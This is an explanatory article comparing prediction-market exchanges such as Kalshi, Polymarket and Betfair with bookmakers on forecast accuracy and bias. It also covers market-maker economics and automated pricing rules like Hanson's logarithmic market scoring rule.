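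Higher-priced contracts won more often, but cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied. Buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. Loss rates fell as prices rose, and contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. On cheap contracts, a gap of two percentage points between price and win rate causes large losses. Before fees, a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% on average, whereas a 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time gains about 3%. A forecaster who reads the 5-cent price as a probability overstates the event's chance by two-thirds.

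Takers lost 31.5% per contract on average after fees, and makers lost 9.6%. Both can lose on average because each contract's percentage return counts equally, whatever the contract cost. When a buyer who paid 5 cents loses to one who paid 95 cents, the first is down 100% and the second is up only about 5%. In dollars, before fees, one side's loss equals the other's gain. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more gained 2.6%. Takers bought most of the contracts costing 10 cents or less.

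The average gap between Kalshi's prices and outcomes shrank every day over the ten days before closing, with a sharp drop on the last. But cheap contracts were about as overpriced at the final trade as they had been ten days earlier. Accuracy can improve while this bias persists because most uncertainty disappears as an event approaches, even if traders remain too slow to give up on longshots.

The Betfair model cannot explain these results. If beliefs are right on average, makers should earn their highest returns on cheap contracts, but makers on Kalshi lost money on those contracts. Bürgi and colleagues could fit the data only by assuming that the crowd's average belief lies about 9% of the way from the truth to 50%, so that an event with a 10% chance gets an average estimate of 13.6%. Kalshi's prices therefore have the same bias as an ordinary bookmaker's, even though no firm chose it.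 The size of the bias depends on who is trading.

Traders seeking profit have not eliminated the bias, and Bürgi and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The markets were small, with a median of $8,982 staked per contract. Returns on the profitable contracts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33% around the 2.6% average. Few traders may have known about the bias. It was weaker in the first months of 2025 than in 2024, which may mean traders were learning.

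### What the calibration studies can show

Kalshi's own researchers have since used public data to score 2.3 million bets on the exchange from its launch to mid-2026. Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy*, reports Brier scores of 0.02 just before markets closed and about 0.09 three months earlier. Prices were most accurate for elections and economic figures, and less accurate for sports and "mentions" markets, which ask whether a person will say a particular word.

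Anyone can check the calculation, but the low scores are not very impressive, because two-thirds of the prices that Bürgi and colleagues collected were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents. A forecaster who knows only the base rate also scores well on such lopsided questions. Hoffman's article puts the 0.09 on a par with the scores of "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, but the comparison isn't very informative unless they answered the same questions.

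In a similar academic study covering a broader set of questions, Dickerson, Gilead and colleagues collected about a million settled contracts and questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes their finding that events given a p% chance happened about p% of the time, with consistent errors in some important subjects. Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus collects people's forecasts without running a market, so the study shows that pooled forecasts can be well calibrated but not that real-money trading is the reason. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration is the wrong standard because uninformative forecasts can also be well calibrated.

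Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University compared three exchanges using 2,500 political markets with $2.5 billion of trading over the last five weeks of the 2024 US election. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that PredictIt was right in 93% of its markets, Kalshi in 78% and Polymarket in 67%. PredictIt, unlike the other two, limits how much each customer can stake.

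Jack Such of Kalshi replied that the study misunderstood prediction markets and that the proper test is calibration, on which he said Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate". He has a point about the headline figures. If a market counts as right when the likelier side wins, an exchange that prices a hundred contracts at 60 cents and pays out on sixty of them is perfectly calibrated but right only 60% of the time. But Clinton and Huang also used Brier scores, and a market that quoted only base rates would pass Such's calibration test. Many of the markets in the sample also depended on the same election, so they were far from independent.

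Clinton told DL News that accuracy was not the main point. The three exchanges priced the same presidential contract differently, and their daily price changes were largely unrelated. If traders had been reacting to political news, the prices should have moved together. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, prices tended to reverse one day's move the next day. Contracts on a Democratic win by 6 to 7 points and a Republican win by the same margin occasionally rose or fell together, although the two outcomes could not both happen.

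Clinton and Huang blame large speculators, such as a French trader known as Théo, who held more than a fifth of the Yes shares on Trump. But Trump won, so Théo could equally have been a well-informed trader who moved the price in the right direction, and one election isn't enough to tell which he was.

In a Federal Reserve paper, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared Kalshi's prices on inflation, growth, unemployment and interest rates with good rival forecasts from surveys and financial markets. They recommend Kalshi as a benchmark because its prices update continuously and cover the whole range of outcomes. Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) quotes the paper as crediting Kalshi with a "perfect forecast record" the day before the Fed's interest-rate decisions.

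That record depends heavily on a single meeting. Katz told Fortune (2026) that much of Kalshi's advantage came from September 2024, when the Fed cut rates by half a percentage point and other forecasters were divided. It was the only decision in the study period that those forecasters got wrong. The paper makes a good case that Kalshi's prices are fast and detailed, but has little evidence that they are more accurate.

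The New York Times similarly found that prediction markets did no better than polling-based forecasts for most of the 2026 midterm campaign and did better only as Election Day approached and the polls went stale, according to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) found that scores in those markets also improved late, slowly between 48 and 30 hours before the end and much faster in the last 12 hours.

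### Does more money make prices more accurate?

If informed money corrects prices, busier markets should be more accurate. An article in the magazine Asterisk (2026) tested this on Kalshi and Polymarket. It started with about 194,000 markets, removed subjects such as sport, cryptocurrency and entertainment, and used AI tools to pick out those that could be useful to someone other than a bettor. It then scored the accuracy of prices in the remaining 5,703 settled markets at 7, 30 and 90 days before they settled.

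Higher volume was associated with better accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or more, which made up about a quarter of the sample. The relationship was not statistically significant in shorter markets. Asterisk's contributor suggests that busy short markets may attract people who find the topic entertaining rather than people who know about it, or that a few large bettors may account for much of the volume. The contributor decided which markets counted as useful and runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and so competes with prediction markets. But the result for short markets agrees with other evidence.

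Bürgi and colleagues sorted Kalshi's contracts into five groups by volume and found the bias against cheap contracts in all five. It was strongest in the group with the least trading, but beyond that neither more volume nor larger average trades reduced it. Polymarket, the largest exchange in the Vanderbilt comparison, did worst. Hypermind, a small prediction market, scored its own 1,141 settled questions and found its accuracy on par with that of Polymarket and Kalshi (Servan-Schreiber, 2026, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*), though the three sites did not all price the same questions.

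Exchange prices can be inaccurate when markets are very thin. Six days before the 2024 election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts, which drew $236,000 between them. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) gives Kalshi a Brier score of 0.241 on these districts, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecasts scored 0.192 and did better in 20 of the 24 districts. Kalshi beat FiveThirtyEight in the state presidential contests, where its contracts drew $47.5 million. Kalshi's early markets on Covid-19 averaged $8,000 each, and Asterisk cites one that gave a 3% chance to more than 35,000 cases in Germany in the last week of December 2021. Cases passed that threshold after the Omicron variant arrived.

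A market needs some minimum amount of trading before its price is informative. Above that level, who trades seems to affect accuracy more than how much money they bring. The long wait for payment on distant questions, including those about AI, is a separate problem.

### The professionals behind the prices

Many of the traders who post offers on Kalshi are professionals, although Kalshi advertises that its customers trade with each other and not against a house. Market makers post offers as a business, usually on both sides of a market. Designated firms on Kalshi must keep offers on both sides in return for lower fees, and the trading company Susquehanna was reportedly the first to sign up. Whelan notes that software places a huge share of the bets on Betfair.

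Sources disagree about how much professionals matter on Kalshi. The exchange has said that big institutions account for only about 5% of matched bids, and that the rest come from more than 2,000 smaller market makers, some of them individuals. *Kalshi Says its Edge Comes from Retail Traders* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, credits ordinary users for its accuracy. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) argues that most customers end up trading against professionals. Both accounts can be true if many of the smaller market makers are also professionals.

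Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, use 41.6 million Kalshi trades to show how these makers earn their money. The trades come from two types of market. One type concerns a single company or person, such as whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl, where a few people may already know the answer. The other concerns broad quantities such as inflation or the S&P 500.

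On a stock exchange, a market maker buys slightly below the going price, sells slightly above it and tries to end the day holding nothing. Makers on prediction markets mostly hold their bets until settlement, as a bookmaker does. Bartlett and O'Hara found this in Polymarket's records, which show each account's positions. A maker who sells a contract at 50 cents to someone who knows that the event will happen therefore loses the full 50 cents. Their condition for a maker to stay in business is

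s + (1 − α)σ ≥ αℓ

where α is the share of takers who know the outcome, ℓ is the loss on a contract sold to one of them, s is the income per contract from the spread, and σ is the average amount by which the other takers overpay. If one taker in five knows the outcome of a 50-cent contract, the right-hand side is 10 cents. The spread brings in only about 3 cents, so the other takers must overpay by almost 9 cents each.

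Takers overpay because they like to bet that things will happen. In the markets about one company or person, takers bought Yes in 60% of trades, but only 31% of the markets ended in Yes. Yes contracts were overpriced at every price level, not just among longshots. Makers won 63.4% of their contracts, gaining 16.3 cents on each win and losing 23.1 cents on each loss. Their average profit was 1.9 cents per contract, compared with 0.8 cents in the broad markets. These figures ignore fees and assume that all makers hold to settlement.

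When the actor Mark Wahlberg did not appear at the Super Bowl, makers earned $1.18 million on the market for whether he would attend. In the Bezos market, friends of his stepson traded on what they had heard about Bezos's plans, and makers still earned $29,274.

Kalshi's makers profit from a predictable habit of their customers, much as Levitt's bookmaker profited from the popularity of favourites. But on Kalshi any other trader can post a better offer, so no single maker can shade the price, and the bias lasts because too few traders post one.

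Dealer-set and exchange prices are therefore more alike than their definitions suggest. In both, professionals may post the offers and lose money when their prices are wrong. But Kalshi's public data do not identify accounts, so outsiders cannot check a market maker's record as they can a bookmaker's.

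## When both price the same event, which forecasts better?

In *Prediction accuracy of different market structures*, Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch (2010) compared prices on the Betfair exchange with those eight bookmakers quoted at the same time. The comparison covered all 5,478 matches played over three seasons in the top football leagues of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Betfair had the lower, and so better, Brier score for home wins, draws and away wins.

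| Result | Betfair | Average bookmaker | Gap | Gap as a share of the bookmaker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.2221 | 0.2235 | 0.0014 | 0.6% |
| Draw | 0.1989 | 0.1993 | 0.0004 | 0.2% |
| Away win | 0.1714 | 0.1730 | 0.0016 | 0.9% |

The gap is consistent and always under 1%. It is a little larger when measured as improvement over a forecaster who gave every home team 50% and so scored 0.25. The bookmakers improved on that score by 0.0265 and Betfair by 0.0279, which is about 5% more. If Betfair's probability for the home team had been exactly right every time, a bookmaker scoring 0.0014 worse would have been off by about 3.7 percentage points on a typical match, because the expected score rises with the square of the error.

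Adding Betfair's price to the odds of any one of the eight bookmakers also improved the forecast. A betting test supported this finding. Bets with the bookmakers lost 12.4% on average, while bets placed only where a bookmaker's odds implied a lower probability than Betfair's lost 2.8%.

Some of that improvement may come from the favourite-longshot bias in bookmakers' odds rather than from better knowledge of football. Bookmakers' implied probabilities tend to be too low for favourites, so a rule that picks outcomes the bookmaker considers less likely than Betfair does will pick many favourites, and bets on favourites lose less on average anyway.

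### Racing, and a tie in English football

The exchange's advantage is clearer in British horse racing. Smith, Paton and Vaughan Williams (2006), in *Market Efficiency in Person-to-Person Betting*, matched exchange and traditional odds on the same races and found significantly lower biases on the exchanges. In a version of the paper in a university archive, they also call the exchanges efficient even in the strong sense, meaning that inside information would not help a bettor. The published abstract makes only the comparative claim, which is safer to rely on.

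In *Do bookmakers possess superior skills to bettors in predicting outcomes?* (2009), the same three economists fitted a regression that estimates each horse's chance of beating the others in its race. They found that exchange odds had more predictive value than bookmakers' odds in markets with plenty of money available. Because bookmakers and exchange customers can watch each other's prices, the economists repeated the test on cases where the two diverged significantly, and exchange odds were again more informative. Shin expected dealers to have the most to fear from insiders in racing, so the gap might be widest there.

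In football, later evidence suggests that the two forecast about equally well. *Information and predictability* (Reade, 2014) uses prices from just before kick-off on 7,622 matches in the top five English divisions, from 58 bookmakers and three exchanges. The mean squared errors (Brier scores) are almost identical. To three decimal places, the exchanges scored better in five of the fifteen combinations of division and result, the bookmakers scored better in three, and the two were equal in seven. No gap exceeded 0.002. In the Premier League, the most likely result according to exchange prices occurred 55.9% of the time, against 55.3% for bookmaker prices, a difference that was not statistically significant.

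The biases did differ. Reade fitted a line relating each source's implied probabilities to how often the events happened. For bookmakers, the estimated frequency was about 8.7% for outcomes at an implied 10% and about 72.1% for outcomes at 70%, which is the usual favourite-longshot bias. For exchanges, the estimates were 10.6% and 69.1%, a slight bias in the opposite direction.

Reade notes that the tie is consistent with an earlier German study, Spann and Skiera (2009), which compared the state-run bookmaker Oddset with a play-money prediction market and a tipster at the newspaper *Sport Bild*. The tipster did worse than both. In Reade's data, too, the tips posted by website users were clearly worse than either kind of price.

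The two football studies differ in several ways. Reade's prices date from 2011 to 2014, when bookmakers updated their odds constantly, and come from just before kick-off. By then, any information in one market had had time to reach the other.

### Kalshi, Polymarket and American football

Newer studies compare prediction markets with American bookmakers, usually called sportsbooks. In *Prediction Markets vs. Sportsbooks*, an undergraduate thesis at Claremont McKenna College, Cotti (2026) scored Kalshi and DraftKings on 285 NFL games at three points in the week before each game. Kalshi's Brier scores were slightly better, but the difference was only marginally significant. It largely disappeared once Cotti controlled for how each platform distributes its quoted probabilities, which suggests that the gap came from how the platforms quote odds rather than from Kalshi's customers knowing more.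 Both platforms also became less accurate as the game approached, the reverse of what most studies find.

*Sportsbook Pricing vs. Prediction Markets*, a personal analysis published online, finds the opposite for the same number of games in the same season. The average of seven sportsbooks scored 0.2101, better than Polymarket's 0.2224. That 5.5% gap is almost nine times as large as the one on home wins in Franck's study. Despite $1.14 billion of trading, Polymarket did no better than the statistical model of the sports network ESPN, which scored 0.2216.

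But the author concedes that the prices may come from different times, since the sportsbooks' closing odds date from moments before kick-off and Polymarket's markets opened weeks earlier. For example, before Houston played at Baltimore in week five, Polymarket's probability of a Houston win rose from 20.5% to 53.5%. Houston won, so the early price scores 0.632 and the late one 0.216. Using the early price for that game alone would worsen the average over the season's 285 games by 0.0015, as much as the gap between Betfair and the bookmakers on home wins.

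The sportsbook side had another advantage because it was an average of seven prices, and averaging cancels some of each firm's errors. Cotti's thesis did not average DraftKings' prices with those of other firms.

The single NFL season in Cotti's study is too short to detect a gap as small as the 0.0014 that Franck's study found. Suppose one source gives a team a 52% chance of winning and another gives it 48%. The first source's score is better by 0.04 if the team wins and worse by 0.04 if it loses. Over 285 independent games with disagreements of this size, luck alone would typically move the difference in average scores by about 0.0024 in either direction. Over the 5,478 matches in Franck's study, luck would typically move it by only about 0.0005, which is why that study could detect the gap.

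### Which price moves first

Some researchers avoid the problem of noisy outcomes by asking which price reacts first to news. In *Exchange vs Dealers*, Croxson and Reade (2011) compared in-play prices from Britain's two largest bookmakers with those on the Betfair exchange. They found some evidence that the exchange's prices move first and the bookmakers' prices follow. The exchange also offered customers better returns.

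*Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) compares prices for the 2024 US presidential election at nine venues, including the low-margin bookmaker Pinnacle. It estimates each venue's information share, a measure from stock-market research of how much of the lasting movement in a common price originates there. In the main comparison of six venues, Polymarket and Betfair together accounted for nearly 85% of that movement, and no sportsbook accounted for more than 11%. Betfair's price changed in 5.4% of five-minute intervals, Polymarket's in 1.1%, and the sportsbooks' in between 0.1% and 0.4%.

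The main comparison leaves out Pinnacle, the strongest dealer, because its odds were available only from July. The sportsbook prices also come from periodic snapshots, which may make them look slower than they were. A price that moves first is not necessarily more accurate, and a single election cannot test accuracy. Kalshi opened its election contracts on 4 October and gained a noticeable information share within 32 days, but Aktuğ and Torul do not attribute this to its exchange design, because the period was short and the election was approaching.

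If bookmakers follow an exchange within minutes, their closing odds include its information, so comparing the two at kick-off understates what the exchange contributed. A tie like the one Reade found could mean that the two forecast equally well or that one set of prices follows the other.

### How removing the margin can create a gap

Scoring a bookmaker's forecasts requires removing the overround first, and the choice of method can change the score by as much as the difference under study. The usual method is proportional scaling. Another uses Shin's model of insiders in reverse. It finds the share of insiders at which the model would produce the bookmaker's odds from probabilities that add up to 1, and takes those probabilities as the forecast. For Paddy Power's odds on the England–Serbia match, that share is 3.8%. A third, the power method, raises the inverse of each of the odds to the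 same exponent, chosen so that the results add up to 1. For the same match, the exponent is 1.112.

| Method | England | Draw | Serbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddy Power, proportional scaling | 74.6% | 16.9% | 8.5% |
| Paddy Power, Shin's model | 76.8% | 16.0% | 7.2% |
| Paddy Power, power method | 78.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% |
| Betfair midpoint | 77.2% | 15.9% | 7.0% |

From the same three odds, proportional scaling puts the bookmaker's probability for England 2.6 percentage points below the exchange's, Shin's model puts it 0.4 points below, and the power method puts it above. If Betfair's 77.2% was the true probability, proportional scaling adds 0.0007 to the bookmaker's expected Brier score, which is half the gap on home wins in Franck's study, and Shin's model adds almost nothing. Most matches are less lopsided than this one, so the average effect is smaller.

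Štrumbelj (2014), in *On determining probability forecasts from betting odds*, tested methods for converting odds to probabilities against results and found Shin's more accurate than proportional scaling or regression. Whelan's objections to Shin's estimates of insider betting do not make the method less useful for this purpose, because it works by taking more of the margin off longshots, regardless of why bookmakers put it there. Štrumbelj also found that some bookmakers forecast significantly better than others, and that exchange odds were not always the best source, especially in smaller markets.

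No method of removing the bookmaker's margin is best everywhere. In the NFL analysis, simple scaling of the seven-book average beat every version that used Shin's model. *A view from the Pinnacle*, a blog analysis of European football odds, uses a power method and notes that bookmakers do not disclose how they spread their margin, so every method is an approximation. A researcher who tries several methods and reports only one can bias the result in either direction. It is safer to choose the method using earlier seasons, or to report results for all of them and check whether the ranking stays the same.

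A small margin leaves less room for this kind of error, which is one reason to use Pinnacle's odds rather than Paddy Power's to represent dealers in a comparison. The blog tested Pinnacle indirectly, by placing a hypothetical $1 bet at another bookmaker whenever that bookmaker's odds were better than the fair odds implied by Pinnacle's probabilities. If those probabilities were right, the 31,247 such bets since 2012 should have earned 3.8%. They earned 3.6%, which is good evidence that Pinnacle's probabilities are calibrated over the long run.

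In the same test with Pinnacle's closing odds since the 2023/24 season, the average return was 1.9%, compared with an expected 4.2%. The blog suggests luck, a decline at Pinnacle, or arbitrage bettors pushing its odds the wrong way. Luck is a serious possibility because the average return on 6,806 bets would have a standard error of 1.2 percentage points even if every bet were at even odds, and longer odds would make it larger.

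### Calibration or resolution?

A dealer's Brier score gets worse if it shades its prices or lacks information. Shading harms calibration by moving prices in a predictable direction, so anyone with enough past odds can correct for it. Missing information harms resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and adjusting the odds can't restore it.

Hegarty and Whelan's football data give a sense of how much shading can reduce accuracy. The bookmakers' implied probabilities were about 2 points too high on the least likely tenth of outcomes and 3 points too low on the most likely tenth. The squared errors are 0.0004 and 0.0009, with very little error in between, so the average is well below the 0.0014 in Franck's study. But the 12.4% average loss suggests that margins were much wider in Franck's seasons. If the bias was twice as large, the squared error would have been four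 times as large, which could account for most of the gap.

The results for draws fit this reading, because the gap in Franck's study was smallest for draws and Hegarty and Whelan's model predicts little shading on them. But draws are also hard to predict, so even an exchange with better information would probably not have forecast them much better.

In Reade's results, the two kinds of price had different biases but nearly equal scores, because biases that small barely affect the score. An error of 2.1 points on a 70% favourite worsens the score by only 0.0004. Just before kick-off in English football, the two kinds of price therefore differed slightly in calibration, with no visible difference in resolution.

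Racing looks different. The regression in the 2009 study estimates from the data how strongly winning chances depend on the odds, so a bias that stretches all the odds in the same way has little effect on its results. The exchange still did better, which suggests that its customers were better at picking out the likely winners. This advantage in resolution may be limited to events on which some people hold private information.

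### Who bets where

An exchange may forecast better because of its rules or its customers. The bettors whom soft bookmakers turn away gather on exchanges, so comparing prices partly means comparing two groups of people.

Margins add to the effect even when the customers are the same. If a bookmaker believes an event has a 50% chance and keeps the 6.8% margin that Paddy Power had on England, it offers odds of 1.86, and a customer profits on average only if the true chance is above 53.7%. A customer who backs the event at 2.00 on Betfair and pays 2% commission profits on average if the true chance is above 50.5%. Informed customers therefore have reason to bet against an error of two or three points at the exchange but not at the bookmaker. An error of 3.7 points on every home win would be enough to produce the whole gap in Franck's table.

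*The Distribution of Information in Speculative Markets* (Brown, 2014) uses a change in Betfair's charges to test how much the accuracy of Betfair's prices depends on its best customers. In June 2011 Betfair began taking up to 60% of future profits from the roughly 0.1% of customers who had made more than £250,000 over the life of their account and had bet in more than 1,000 markets. Brown collected prices on 11,307 British and Irish races from before and after the change, and used bookmakers' odds on the same races as a control in case the later races were harder to predict.

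Some of the best-informed bettors seem to have left Betfair. Its average odds rose from 49 to 55 while the bookmakers' barely moved, as one would expect if the people posting offers had less to fear from insiders. But the power of Betfair's prices to explain the winners fell by only 0.7%, compared with 0.5% for the bookmakers' prices, and the difference was not significant. Brown concludes that the other customers had most of the information.

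The control is weaker if bookmakers copy Betfair, as Croxson and Reade's evidence suggests, because their odds would have lost information at the same time and the comparison would hide the loss. The charge also left the winners at least 40% of their profits, so some probably stayed. Brown's test makes it unlikely that a handful of experts supply all the information in exchange prices, but it is weaker evidence about the much larger group of bettors that soft bookmakers turn away.

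An exchange's accuracy depends on the size of its crowd, even when its rules stay the same. Brown and Yang (2018), in *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, studied Betfair's prices on the Queen's Club tennis tournament from 2008 to 2013. In even years the tournament clashed with a football World Cup or European Championship, and trades before matches were about 18% less frequent, though no smaller. Prices in those years were significantly less accurate, both before and during matches. The missing bettors are the likely cause, because player rankings did not differ significantly between odd and even years and the organisers could not choose the tournament's week.

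Not all informed bettors prefer exchanges. Someone staking $10,000 on West Ham may find too few people on an exchange willing to take the other side, whereas Pinnacle will generally accept the bet. The customers of a sharp bookmaker like Pinnacle are therefore more similar to Betfair's than Paddy Power's are, so comparing Pinnacle with Betfair over several thousand matches would come closer to testing the two ways of setting prices.

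To isolate the effect of market structure, an experimenter would have to assign participants to markets at random. Participants would receive private clues of known value about an event, and half would bet with a dealer while the other half traded with each other. Neither group could see the other's price. The dealer would quote odds both for and against each event, so that the experimenter could read both groups' prices from a midpoint without having to choose a method for removing a margin. After enough events, the experimenter could split the Brier scores into reliability and resolution.

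The experimenter would also have to decide what the dealer knows. The experiment would test only the trading rules if the dealer had no information of its own, but it would also test the firm's forecasting if the dealer employed good forecasters. Real bookmakers do employ them, so results from an uninformed dealer might not apply to real bookmakers.

Flutter, which owns the bookmaker Paddy Power and the Betfair exchange, could do something similar with real bets. It could offer some minor matches on only one of the two, chosen at random. Paddy Power then could not copy Betfair's prices on those matches, provided that rivals did not price them either. The two would still have different customers unless Paddy Power also stopped restricting the ones who win.

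## How can a single price-setter learn from many traders?

A dealer that accepts bets from well-informed customers can use those bets to improve its own forecast, as sharp bookmakers do. The more weight the dealer gives to customers' orders relative to its own opinion, the further each bet should move the price. Price-setters range from a bookmaker that ignores orders to an exchange, where the price comes entirely from orders. Economists and computer scientists have designed price-setters for much of the range between these extremes.

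### Each order as evidence

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, model a stock-exchange dealer who cannot tell which customers have inside information. Their reasoning also applies to a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. Suppose the dealer starts with a probability of 50%, one customer in five knows the outcome, and the others are equally likely to buy or sell, for reasons of their own. If the event is going to happen, the next customer buys with probability 60% (the informed 20% plus half of the other 80%). If it isn't, the next customer buys with probability 40%.

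A purchase is therefore 1.5 times as likely when the event is going to happen as when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the dealer should multiply its odds (the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) by 1.5. The odds rise from 1 to 1.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 60%.

The dealer can work this out before anyone arrives, so it sells at 0.60 and buys at 0.40, the prices at which it breaks even. On average, 10 of every 100 customers are informed buyers, and the dealer loses 40 cents to each, or $4 in total. Another 40 are uninformed buyers who overpay by 10 cents each, which also comes to $4. The spread exists even though this dealer has no running costs and makes no profit.

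A second purchase in a row raises the estimate to about 69%, while a sale after the first purchase returns it to 50%. If the event is going to happen, the dealer needs about 40 trades on average to become more than 95% sure of it, or about 150 if only one customer in ten is informed. Glosten and Milgrom show that, when the informed share is small, halving it roughly halves the spread and quadruples the number of trades needed.

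The larger the informed share the dealer assumes, the more it moves its price after each trade. If it thinks nobody is informed, the multiplier is 1 and the price never moves, much like the point spreads in Levitt's data, which bookmakers hardly changed before a game. If it thinks nine customers in ten are informed, one purchase moves the price from 50% to 95%, and the dealer's own forecast barely matters.

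A bookmaker can learn more from a trade because it knows who its customers are. If half of the customers with similar records are informed, a purchase by one of them should move a 50% estimate to 75%. If only one in fifty is informed, the purchase should move the estimate to just 51%. The dealer must know the informed share to make either update, and Glosten and Milgrom assume that it does.

Too many informed customers can close one or both sides of the market. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's numerical examples, uninformed customers become less willing to buy as the price rises, and once 30% of customers are informed, the dealer cannot break even at any selling price. The dealer can still buy in that example, but buying can stop too if uninformed customers also become less willing to sell as the price falls. With both sides closed, the dealer learns nothing, and the market stays shut until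 the information comes out some other way. Glosten and Milgrom point out that everyone could be better off if the dealer took losses on some trades and recovered them on others.

Das and Magdon-Ismail find in *Adapting to a Market Shock* that when uncertainty is extreme, a monopolist dealer can offer more generous terms than competing dealers would, because it accepts early losses to learn the new value quickly, and profits later. A sponsor that wants the forecast for its own use doesn't need to recover those losses.

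### A formula that pays for information

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a price-setter that makes no forecast of its own beyond its opening price and limits its sponsor's loss to a fixed amount. It is based on the logarithmic scoring rule, which pays a forecaster who reports probability r an amount b ln r if the event happens and b ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, plus a constant. The number b sets the size of the payments. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects b[p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)] plus the constant. The slope of the bracketed expression, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p, so the rule is proper.

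Hanson then lets people take turns. Anyone may replace the current report r₀ with a new one, r₁, by collecting the score of the new report and paying the score of the old one. The net payment is

b ln(r₁/r₀) if the event happens, and b ln[(1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀)] if it doesn't.

This is a bet in disguise. Someone who pays c for x contracts worth $1 each gains x − c if the event happens and loses c if it doesn't. Matching these to the two payments gives

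c = b ln[(1 − r₀)/(1 − r₁)]

x = b × (the change in the logarithm of the odds)

Suppose the market opens at 50%, where the logarithm of the odds is zero, and traders have since bought q contracts in total. The logarithm of the odds is then q/b, so the price is

p = e^(q/b) / (1 + e^(q/b))

Putting this price into the formula for c shows that raising the total from q₀ to q₁ costs C(q₁) − C(q₀), where

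C(q) = b ln(1 + e^(q/b))

C is the cost function, and the price is its slope, the cost per contract of a tiny purchase. A sale counts as a negative purchase. This pricing rule is called the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Chen and Pennock (2010) report in *Designing Markets for Prediction* that other proper scoring rules yield automated market makers in the same way, but that the LMSR became the standard one, with users including Yahoo! and Microsoft. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) used it in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* to let software agents and people trade together.

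With b = 100 and an opening price of 0.5, a trader who believes the chance is 80% would pay $91.6 for 138.6 contracts, or about 66 cents each, to move the price to 0.8. The trader gains $47.0 if the event happens and loses the $91.6 if it doesn't. By the trader's own estimate, the expected gain is 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6, or $19.3. Stopping at 0.7 would bring an expected $16.7, and moving the price to 0.9 would bring $14.8. A trader who trades only once, has enough money and doesn't mind risk therefore does best by moving the price to exactly what they believe.

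A second trader, who believes 60%, then sells until the price falls from 0.8 to 0.6. This trader loses 28.8 if the event happens and gains 69.3 if it doesn't. If it happens, the sponsor pays the two traders a total of 47.0 − 28.8 = 18.2, the same as it would have paid one trader for moving the price straight from 0.5 to 0.6. For a given outcome, the sponsor's total payment depends only on the opening and final prices, so it doesn't grow with the number of traders. The sponsor loses the most, b ln 2 or 69.3, when the final price reaches certainty and turns out right.

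Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) explains that the LMSR is a way of paying one expert when it has a single trader, and becomes a market when it has many. It can also attract trades where an exchange would not. Chen and Pennock note that, because one trader's gain on an exchange is another's loss, perfectly rational traders who care only about profit would refuse each other's offers, each suspecting that the other knows something. Under the LMSR, the sponsor's money gives them a reason to trade.

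The LMSR moves its price much as Glosten and Milgrom's dealer does. With b = 100, a purchase of 40.5 contracts multiplies the odds by 1.5. One purchase from the dealer has the same effect if the dealer thinks a fifth of its customers are informed. The dealer sells at 0.60, its estimate after the purchase, but the LMSR charges an average of 0.55 because its price climbs from 0.50 to 0.60 during the purchase. If the contracts are worth 0.60, the sponsor loses about 5 cents on each, which is what it pays for the information.

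### Choosing b

The sponsor has to choose b in advance, and the choice affects almost everything about the market. The table assumes an opening price of 0.5.

| b | Sponsor's largest possible loss ($) | Price after one person spends $20 | Cost of moving the price to 0.8 ($) | Expected gain from that move for someone who believes 80% ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.93 | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 69.3 | 0.59 | 91.6 | 19.3 |
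| 1,000 | 693 | 0.51 | 916 | 193 |

With a small b, the sponsor risks little, but one careless person with $20 can push the price to 93%, and nobody earns much by correcting it. Raising b lets a good forecast earn more, but small traders then hardly move the price and the sponsor can lose more. Changing the formula doesn't remove this trade-off. Chen and Pennock (2007), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, show that, for a fixed limit on losses, some formulas can absorb larger trades at prices near 50% and others at extreme prices, but none does better at every price.

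Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, work out what b does to accuracy. They split the gap between the market price and the true probability into parts:

true probability − current price = sampling error + market-maker bias + convergence error

Sampling error exists because each trader has a noisy idea of the truth. If the traders' errors are independent, quadrupling the number of traders roughly halves the sampling error, whatever pricing formula the market maker uses. Market-maker bias is the gap between the price the traders would settle on among themselves and the price they settle on when trading with the market maker. Convergence error is the error that remains because trading hasn't finished.

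The bias arises because cautious traders stop buying before the price reaches their beliefs. Dudík and colleagues assume a standard form of risk aversion, under which each trader has a fixed appetite for risk that works like a budget. Let W be the sum of these budgets. For a yes/no question, their equations imply that trading stops when

log odds of the price = (W × traders' average log odds + b × opening log odds) / (W + b)

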